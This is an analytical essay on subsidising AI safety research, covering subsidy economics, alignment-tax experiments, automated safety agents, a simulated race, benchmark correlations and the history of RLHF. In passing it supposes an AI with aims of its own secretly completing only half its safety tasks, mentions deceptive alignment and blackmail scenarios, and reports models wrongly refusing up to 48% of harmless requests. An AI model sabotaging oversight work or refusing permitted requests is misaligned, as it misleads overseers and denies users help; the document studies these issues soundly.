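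The effect of R&D subsidies seems to depend heavily on company size. Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, studied a large Czech subsidy programme by comparing companies on either side of the funding cutoff. In small and medium-sized companies, each unit of subsidy went with about 2.3 units of additional R&D spending. In large companies, the subsidies replaced private spending. Limited access to finance helped explain the difference, since a company that cannot borrow may be unable to start good projects. Pless (2020), in *Are "Complementary Policies" Substitutes?*, found a similar divide in Britain, where grants and tax credits reinforced each other in small companies but not in larger ones.

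None of this research covers AI safety, but the leading AI developers are more like the large companies. They can raise billions of dollars, so a grant for safety research they already want to do will probably lead to little extra research. University researchers and small non-profit groups are more likely to have projects they can't fund. The leading developers are often short of chips, so free computing power might change their behaviour more than cash would, but they could also use it to advance capabilities.

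Even additional spending does not guarantee additional safety research. Fornaro cites work by Chen and colleagues (2021) showing that Chinese companies responded to a tax incentive partly by relabelling other expenses as R&D. Relabelling other AI work as safety research would be a form of safety-washing. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008) found that subsidies in rich countries raised R&D spending by more than R&D employment, which suggests that some of the money may have gone into higher pay. This could also happen in AI safety, where few people have the necessary training. Although the small Czech companies spent more on R&D, Bajgar and Srholec found no increase in patents.

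Research that promises a developer little profit is the least likely to happen without a subsidy, and it often has little capability spillover. Funders therefore have two reasons to prefer it, though they may also have to pay developers to use the results. For profitable research, funders can try to pay only for work that developers wouldn't do anyway. Koski and Fornaro (2022), a study included in Fornaro's review, found that tax credits raised R&D spending most when they applied only to increases in a company's R&D, not to the whole amount.

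Governments can also do the research themselves. Brazil set up public agricultural research centres from the 1970s onwards. Akerman and colleagues (2025), also covered in Fornaro's review, found that the centres increased research on the country's own soils and crops, without displacing work at other institutions, and raised farm productivity. A public laboratory could similarly study AI dangers that customers do not pay to avoid.

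The evidence on ordinary R&D needs adjusting for AI safety because economists count it as a success when subsidised research helps people who never received the money. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that US health research grants led to patents in areas the grants had not targeted, and Myers and Lanahan (2022) found that US energy grants to small companies influenced inventions in distant fields. Knowledge that spreads from AI safety research could likewise help rivals build safer systems, but it could also make their systems more capable. A standard evaluation would count both as benefits, so a programme could be rated highly while increasing the risk it was meant to reduce.

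## Controlled experiments on alignment training and on simulated races

Researchers have run two kinds of experiment that bear on safety subsidies. In one, they test the same AI model with and without a safety method to measure whether the method reduces or increases its capabilities. In the other, they put people in an artificial race and vary how much participants can lose by being careless, to see how competitors respond when the incentive to be careful changes.

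### The first measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested a very simple safety method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Before each question, they gave the model 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python code, the sample conversations lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse. This small loss means little because the formatting of the Lambada questions changed the scores far more than the sample conversations did.

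*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) made the same comparison for RLHF. On seven tests of language and general knowledge, RLHF lowered the average score of small models. It raised the average for the two largest sizes when they answered without worked examples, and made little difference when they were given some. RLHF also made small coding models worse at programming and large ones better, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues warned that safety research on small models alone could mislead people about large ones. They also noted that people had given feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made that feedback better suited to training large models.

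Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but it scored worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests, a test of common sense, and translation from French to English. When the team mixed GPT-3's original training data back in, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on common sense but still scored worse on the other three tests. Most customer requests were unlike these tests. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification and question answering. Whether the safety tax was positive or negative therefore depended on which tasks one counted.

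Good prompts could provide some of the gain without RLHF. The largest InstructGPT was preferred to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt with examples. In Anthropic's programming test, a base model with a suitable prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model. RLHF seems partly to have made existing abilities easier to use, so a comparison with the raw model overstates how much capability RLHF added for customers who knew how to write prompts.

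The Anthropic team also collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance at predicting the other, because an answer that helps with a harmful request scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. The conflict was milder in larger models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. RLHF's effect on capability therefore depends on what the people giving feedback reward, and a funder could pay for only the harmlessness part.

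### Safety training on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training affects these models. They took s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary language model to reason, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with one of two kinds of answer. In the DirectRefusal data, the model thinks briefly and refuses. In the SafeChain data, it reasons at length first. The table shows the average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

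| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model performing worse than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered performance by about seven points and removed only half of the harmful answers. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the tax was lost performance rather than money. A subsidy for that computing time would have left the developer with the same reason to skip the training.

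The first two rows show a different effect, in which greater capability makes safety harder. Reasoning training improved the model's scores, and harmful answers more than tripled with no extra spending on safety. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a positive θ represents this effect. We can't estimate θ from the experiment, though, because test scores and harmful answers are not on the scales their model uses.

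Two other reasoning models built from the same base model gave different results. Training on DirectRefusal lowered each model's science test score by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data and the style was familiar. It lowered the other model, LIMO, by eight points without making it safer, as LIMO's share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

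Other researchers had reported that SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. But the short DirectRefusal answers did the most damage, so the length of the reasoning can't be the only factor.

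### Training methods that reduce the tax

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety methods on three sizes of DeepSeek reasoning model. All four made the models much safer on average. The table shows how much each method changed the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, in percentage points.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
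|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Align | −2.0 | −5.5 | −9.0 |
| STAR-1 | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| TARS | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

In Anthropic's early experiments the alignment tax disappeared as models grew, but here two of the methods lowered scores most in the largest model. The effect also depends on the task. With SAVeR², the 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on one coding test and gained nearly two on general knowledge, while the 14-billion-parameter model gained on coding and lost three points on general knowledge. Some of these differences are noise. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

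SAVeR² limits the tax by checking for conflicts at each step of training. The software calculates one direction of change that would make the model safer, g_s, and another that would make it reason better, g_r. If the two conflict, it removes the part of g_s that points against g_r:

g_s′ = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) · g_r

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), the corrected safety direction is (0, 2). A step in this direction still makes the model safer but no longer reduces its reasoning ability. This guarantee is approximate because it holds only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

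SAVeR² trains the model on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems as well as safety data. When Sun and colleagues left these problems out, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on one mathematics test and one coding test each fell by about three points. The gains in the table may therefore come from the extra capability training and not from the safety training. A better comparison would be with a model trained on the same reasoning problems but no safety data. Without this comparison, a developer could present ordinary capability work as a safety method with a negative tax.

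The mathematics and coding tests also don't measure wrongful refusals, which customers would notice. The original model wrongly refused about 5% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. With SAVeR² the rate rose to 48%, and further training on harmless requests reduced it only to 22%. With SafeChain the rate was 2%, but the model was much less safe.

Sun and colleagues then applied SAVeR² to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The share of its responses to risky prompts with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%, while its general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that the available remedies reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. A good method can thus make the tax small, but none of these tests covers AI agents working alone for hours, which is how people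 increasingly use the strongest models.

A comparison of two models also can't show whether a safer model attracts more customers, whether the revenue pays for a larger successor, or what rivals do with the published method. It leaves out decisions about deployment as well. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that its maker allows onto city streets as well as highways. The car becomes more useful and harder to keep safe, although its software is the same. A safety method could slightly lower every test score and still speed up AI development if it led a company to release a model it had been holding back.

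### AI agents that do safety research

Developers can now use computing power to run automated safety researchers as well as to train models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and leaking private information. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model with two to seven billion parameters for about 30 minutes, received a score, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

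For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. This comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the researchers could not revise their ideas. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, so a full run by a team of five would cost about $960, plus the chips for training.

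Chen and colleagues also measured capability, using 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 tests of whether a model follows exact instructions. They rejected any method that clearly lowered a score. General knowledge scores held steady or improved under eight of the ten methods they reported, and mathematics scores did so under seven. The largest fall in mathematics was ten points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them.

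None of these drops in instruction-following was statistically significant, because with only 200 questions a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to be significant. But chance alone would rarely lower all ten scores, even though the runs shared the same questions and some of the same models. The agents probably made the models safer but somewhat less useful. That loss of usefulness is a positive safety tax, so developers might not adopt these methods without a subsidy or a rule.

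A separate trial used a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating safety training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already had some safety training. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples. If this works more widely, subsidised computing power could produce a lot of safety research without the wait for people to train as researchers.

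Automated safety research would work best for faults that someone can already measure. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Safety research could then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which automated research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe, and through risk compensation they would take more risk in response to a safety gain that did not exist.

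An AI system with aims of its own could also sabotage safety research, a danger that Bowkis and colleagues mention but set aside. Suppose such a system secretly completed only half the safety tasks it could. If output rose in proportion to computing power, a developer would need twice as much computing power to do the same amount of safety research. Subsidised computing power would then produce less safety research than the funder expected, and the accounts would not reveal the problem, because the developer really would have spent the computing power on safety.

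### A race between people

The race models assume that developers calculate their best response to one another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules.

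Each participant played a technology company and raced against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Players who won or tied could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

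For each choice, the next table gives the average earnings over nine rounds, calculated from the rules, of a player who makes that choice every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher risks, a player with these two options does better by choosing Safe against a Safe rival. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe has the higher payoff at every level of risk, though only slightly higher at 90%. Raising the risk therefore gives a player who expects an Unsafe rival little reason to choose Safe.

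Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%, even though an Unsafe player's average earnings against a Safe rival were three-quarters lower at 90%.

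The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their first model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. It differed from each of the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect that was only just statistically significant. The differences were no longer significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. South Africans also made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. The evidence that a higher penalty for carelessness made people more careful is therefore weak.

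The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure was about 1.3 and just short of statistical significance. Part of the larger effect may therefore come from reckless pairs rather than from players reacting to each other.

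The evidence about falling behind is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis excluded each player's first choice of the race. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead somewhat more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

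The rules gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could take risks with little danger of one. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chose Safe once and Unsafe eight times would narrowly lose to a rival who always chose Unsafe, but would keep 16.6 units, compared with an average of 6.8 for tying by always choosing Unsafe. Some choices that seem motivated by fear of falling behind may have been sensible attempts to earn money without winning. A company that lost a real AI race would not be protected from a catastrophe in this way.

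The stakes were also small. Players could earn a bonus of at most £5, and a careless player put nobody else's money at risk. AI companies can lose billions, face lawsuits and regulators, and have months to think about each decision. The experiment is better evidence about how people react to a rival's choices than about how often a real company would cut corners on safety.

### Cheaper caution for developers that are behind

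No group in the experiment received a safety subsidy, but we can infer from the rules what one would change. In each round, Safe pays 1.4 units less than Unsafe, whatever the rival does. A funder could remove this difference by paying 1.4 units for every Safe choice, or 12.6 over nine rounds. But a player who chose Safe would still move half a step less in each round than a rival who chose Unsafe, and would still lose the prize of 100 to that rival.

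Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. Without a subsidy, a player who always chooses Safe earns about 5 units, and one who always chooses Unsafe earns 27. The cash subsidy raises the Safe player's earnings to 18, which is still too little to make Safe the better choice. If safety research instead let a Safe player advance one and a half steps per round, with no change in the payments, the race would end in a tie and the Safe player would earn 55. Safe would then be the better choice at a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, but at 10% an Unsafe player would still earn slightly more, 61.

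By these calculations, paying for research that reduces how much performance developers give up for safety, such as better training methods for reasoning models, is better than covering a developer's safety expenses. Such research lets a developer that is behind be careful without falling further back. But as in Han and colleagues' model of rewards and penalties, speed itself adds no danger in this game, so the calculations leave out any harm from more capable systems arriving sooner.

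## Observed overlap between safety research and capability research

Training experiments measure how one safety method changes one model. Researchers can also look for overlap across the whole field by comparing many released models to see whether the more capable ones score better on safety tests. These comparisons are easy to misread because they are better evidence of how capability affects safety scores than of how safety research affects capability.

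### Comparing safety scores with capability scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first large comparison of this kind. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Each model's value on this combination became its capability score. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, and for 78.3% in a separate group of 27 base models.
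3. They ranked the chat models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order.

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models scored as safer.

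| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Reading long or very difficult material, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 78% to 89% |
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Coping with altered or deliberately tricky text | 46% to 82% |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
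| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards | −43% to −28% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −50% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. For hazardous biology knowledge, the tie exists almost by definition, since a model that knows more biology also knows more of the biology that could help someone build a weapon.

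The measured overlap between safety and capability can depend on the metric. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. One measure of calibration had a correlation of 20% with the chat models' accuracy. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% because it also rewards accuracy. A developer who reported only Brier scores could make a larger model look better calibrated when it was just more accurate.

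### Results from newer models

*Safetywashing* tested models that are now old, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

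A typical question in one widely used bias test mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a 77% correlation between capability and scores on one version of the test. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

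Other parts of safety are separate from capability. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that a leading test of this over-caution did not behave like a capability test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found that a single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation, while three together explained 77%. One "safety score" would therefore hide much of how the models differ.

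The evidence on AI agents is less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) measured the general and scientific knowledge of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 60%) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). When the paper extended the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −16%, and it is unclear from the data whether the relationship really changed.

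Correlations from small samples of models can be misleading. In an earlier comparison of seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour by an agent seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves, with a correlation of −64%. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 50% in either direction. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their strongest correlations are probably real, but the moderate ones could change with a different set of models.

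The relationship between capability and jailbreak resistance may already have changed. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models resisted jailbreaks somewhat less well, while Wang and colleagues found almost no relation in their first group and a correlation of 34% in the larger one. The two teams used different jailbreaks, so this is not a clean comparison over time, but it would be consistent with developers having put more work into preventing jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues also found large differences between companies whose models had similar knowledge scores. After they adjusted for knowledge, the company that made a model explained roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail scenarios and more than half for jailbreaks. Capability therefore doesn't fully determine how a model behaves, and safety work could still make a difference.

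### Why a high correlation is not evidence of spillover

A high correlation could arise because capability improves the safety score, because safety research improves capability, or because rich companies can afford more of both. Base models help to separate these explanations because they have had no preference training, and their scores for avoiding misconceptions still had a correlation of 70% with capability. The computing power used in training also predicted many of the safety scores about as well as capability did. Larger models seem to do better on these tests even when nobody has tried to make them safer, so most of the correlation probably comes from capability improving the scores.

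In the formula for net risk, these correlations therefore help estimate *a*, the effect of capability on hazard, but provide almost no information about σ, the spillover from safety research. Even the estimate of *a* is rough, because the companies in the sample differed in how much effort they put into safety.

A low correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't prove that spillover is absent. Bias scores correlated only weakly with capability across models, but developers could still have learned something useful about training from a particular method for reducing bias.

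The correlations are more useful for judging additionality. If a fault will disappear anyway as models grow, a subsidy for research on it only brings the fix forward. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on faults that persist or get worse as models grow, such as sycophancy. I would apply this advice cautiously, because people use today's models while they wait for better ones, and a rising test score can hide the cases that matter most. If dangerous alignment failures persist in more capable models, as many safety researchers expect, the current preference tests do not detect them.

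To measure spillover itself, researchers would have to follow safety results into capability work. They could do this in at least three ways:

- **Citations.** They could match safety papers with other machine-learning papers of the same age and prominence, and count how often later work on more capable models builds on each group. This would miss whatever companies do not publish, and some citations are only a courtesy.
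- **Use in products.** They could list the methods in the published training recipes of successful models, trace which ones came from safety research, and use training comparisons to estimate what each one added.
- **Release histories.** They could compare similar developers that adopted the same safety method at different times, and check whether the early adopters then released stronger models sooner. There are few leading developers, however, and the early adopters may already have been moving faster.

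The benchmark studies do none of this. Most of what is known about actual spillover comes from individual cases and from arguments about how each kind of research could be used.

### Routes into capability, by area of research

Governments face a version of the funder's problem when they consider sharing safety research with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas of research with countries such as the United States and China in mind. For each area, it considers whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal secrets, or create a chance for sabotage. It relies on arguments and examples and does not measure any of these effects.

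Sharing safety technology with a rival has worked before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safety methods vary widely in how far they can be separated from the AI technology itself.

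Preference training is the clearest case of overlap, and Bucknall and colleagues use RLHF as their example of a safety technique that also improves performance. Scalable oversight, a related area, looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge. Ren and colleagues write that researchers increasingly use the term for rewarding a model's individual reasoning steps and improving its mathematics, which is hard to distinguish from capability work. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions written partly for experiments on oversight, but Wang and colleagues use it to measure capability. Developers who try to raise their scores on it are doing capability research.

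Robustness research covers several different problems. Models that cope well with misspellings and trick questions are generally more capable overall. One test of this kind had a 66% correlation with capability, close to the 62% for the ordinary language test it was adapted from, so the alterations did little to separate robustness from capability. In the same study, resistance to jailbreaks did not correlate positively with capability. Work on jailbreaks is probably more likely to lead to risk compensation than to spillover.

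The evidence on interpretability is thinner. Ren and colleagues left it out because it had no well-established benchmarks. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a way to read and change concepts inside a model, warns that its own work may make people less worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. It adds that developers or countries may then race harder, which would be risk compensation rather than spillover.

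Evaluations measure a system without improving it, so Bucknall and colleagues think they are unlikely to advance capabilities directly. They describe three indirect routes:

- A difficult test can become a target, as developers compete for the best score.
- A precise test for a dangerous ability can guide someone who is trying to build a system with that ability.
- Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do need techniques for getting its best performance, and anyone can use those techniques to make the model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have this instruction built in.

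The third route is the best documented. The example shows that safety evaluators and capability researchers want the same technique, but not that safety evaluators discovered it and capability researchers then borrowed it.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. The process could reveal properties that the system's developers did not know about and might use to improve it. For now this concern is mostly theoretical, because the methods cannot yet handle language models or complex agents. Other kinds of verification carry less risk. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a company used in a training run would probably not help anyone train a better model.

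Monitoring research also appears fairly unlikely to advance general capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) reports that researchers improved anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour, without a substantial gain in general capability. It suggests that researchers who claim to favour safety over capability should test both and publish the comparison.

Shared tools are harder to contain, because software that makes safety experiments easier to run may do the same for capability experiments. Bucknall and colleagues note that new tools may add very little, since AI researchers already have so many. That argument is weaker for a shared computing cluster, because chips are scarce.

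Overall, Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and shared protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents, easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. A funder should not treat this as a ranking of spillover, because evaluations rank low partly for reasons that need not apply when a government funds researchers at home. Testing a model's ability to attack computer networks can expose national secrets, and joint testing gives a rival access to one's systems.

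### Telling safety compute from capability compute

If a government subsidises computing power for safety research inside a company, somebody has to check how the company uses it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects leading developers to track their computing power very closely, because they need to control costs and plan large training runs months ahead. Sorting it by use is harder. The paper's proposed categories include early and late stages of training, evaluation, experiments, and running models for staff or customers. These are stages of work, most of which can serve either safety or capability research. Late-stage training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better code, and an evaluation can test either ability.

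Outsiders face the same difficulty. Gan notes that they can detect and count chips, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Neither fact is enough to establish the purpose of the work. Two training runs may use the same chips, software and base model, and differ only in their data and in what the researchers hope to learn.

Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing power shows how little information is available. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the estimate covered 13–20 July 2026, and that research carried out by AI took about 12% in the same week. Some work could belong to both categories, since AI may have carried out some of the safety research. A single week also can't show how much safety normally takes, since one large experiment could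 change the figure a great deal.

Suppose a company uses 6% of its research computing power for work that everyone would call safety, and another 10% for preference training that makes its models both safer and more useful. If a subsidy requires a safety share of 15%, the company can qualify without running any new experiments by counting the preference training as safety work, which would not be false. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, and a subsidy tied to a share of computing power would give whole companies the same incentive.

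Published research is also hard to sort into safety and capabilities. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to judge whether publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were about safety, based only on their titles. According to the essay, readers should discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two, because an entry in an index of papers is not comparable with a post on a company's front page. Titles also don't show whether a result later helped to train a stronger model.

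Companies have made promises about computing power without settling these questions. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend four years devoting 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems. To check that pledge, an outsider would need to know the total and what the company counted towards the 20%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not solve this problem, because it sets no amount of computing power for safety.

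In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor key measurements, including how the company allocates computing power. With that access, evaluators could inspect a random sample of computing jobs and ask the researchers what each one was for. They would still need a rule for classifying work that serves both safety and capabilities, and the company would have to agree to that rule before spending the subsidy.

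A funder can check more easily how a subsidy is used if it pays for narrowly defined work. An auditor can confirm that a company ran an agreed set of tests on a particular model, or kept a monitor running for a year. It is much harder to confirm that a thousand training experiments were "alignment research". The terms of a subsidy for computing power are therefore easiest to enforce for testing and monitoring, and hardest to enforce for new training methods, where the risk of spillover into capabilities is also greatest. Even for testing, the auditor would need records from before the subsidy began to see whether the company had moved its own chips to capability work.

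## The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

RLHF is the largest real case for testing these ideas. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed it, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT, the product that set off the commercial race in AI. People close to the work still disagree about whether RLHF sped up AI by days or by months.

### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's main developers, describes its early history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 essay. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing. The first project taught software agents simple behaviours in toy environments. A trial with language models the same year did not look promising enough to expand.

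Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started a larger team in 2018. The team completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the work that became InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

ChatGPT also drew on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. In *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history, former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo recalls that the project's leader, John Schulman, described WebGPT partly as safety work, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. ChatGPT kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and RLHF training but dropped the unreliable browsing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

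Safety research also contributed to the underlying models. According to Ngo, Amodei justified building GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly by arguing that safety researchers needed stronger models to work on. Irving supported this and Christiano opposed it. Christiano thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm is about their role in training large language models, not about RLHF. An estimate of RLHF's effect alone could therefore miss a larger effect.

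### Christiano's defence

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences, and for developers to train it to take the actions rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble because people may be unable to judge the consequences, and a system may behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

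He wanted to work on more elaborate methods that might solve these problems, such as using AI systems to help people judge answers. These methods all require a model to learn from expensive human judgements, which most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered impractical. He intended RLHF to show that it could be done, so that people would start on the harder problems.

Christiano argues that this did little to speed up AI. In his view, RLHF was not very important to revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but then companies would have adopted it anyway. More generally, he expects safety research to account for a small part of capability progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they are not trying to speed up progress, and each extra person adds less when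 many people are working at once.

He accepts that this last argument can fail in particular cases. A small group can have a large effect if it removes the main obstacle to selling a product, and his critics believe RLHF removed such an obstacle.

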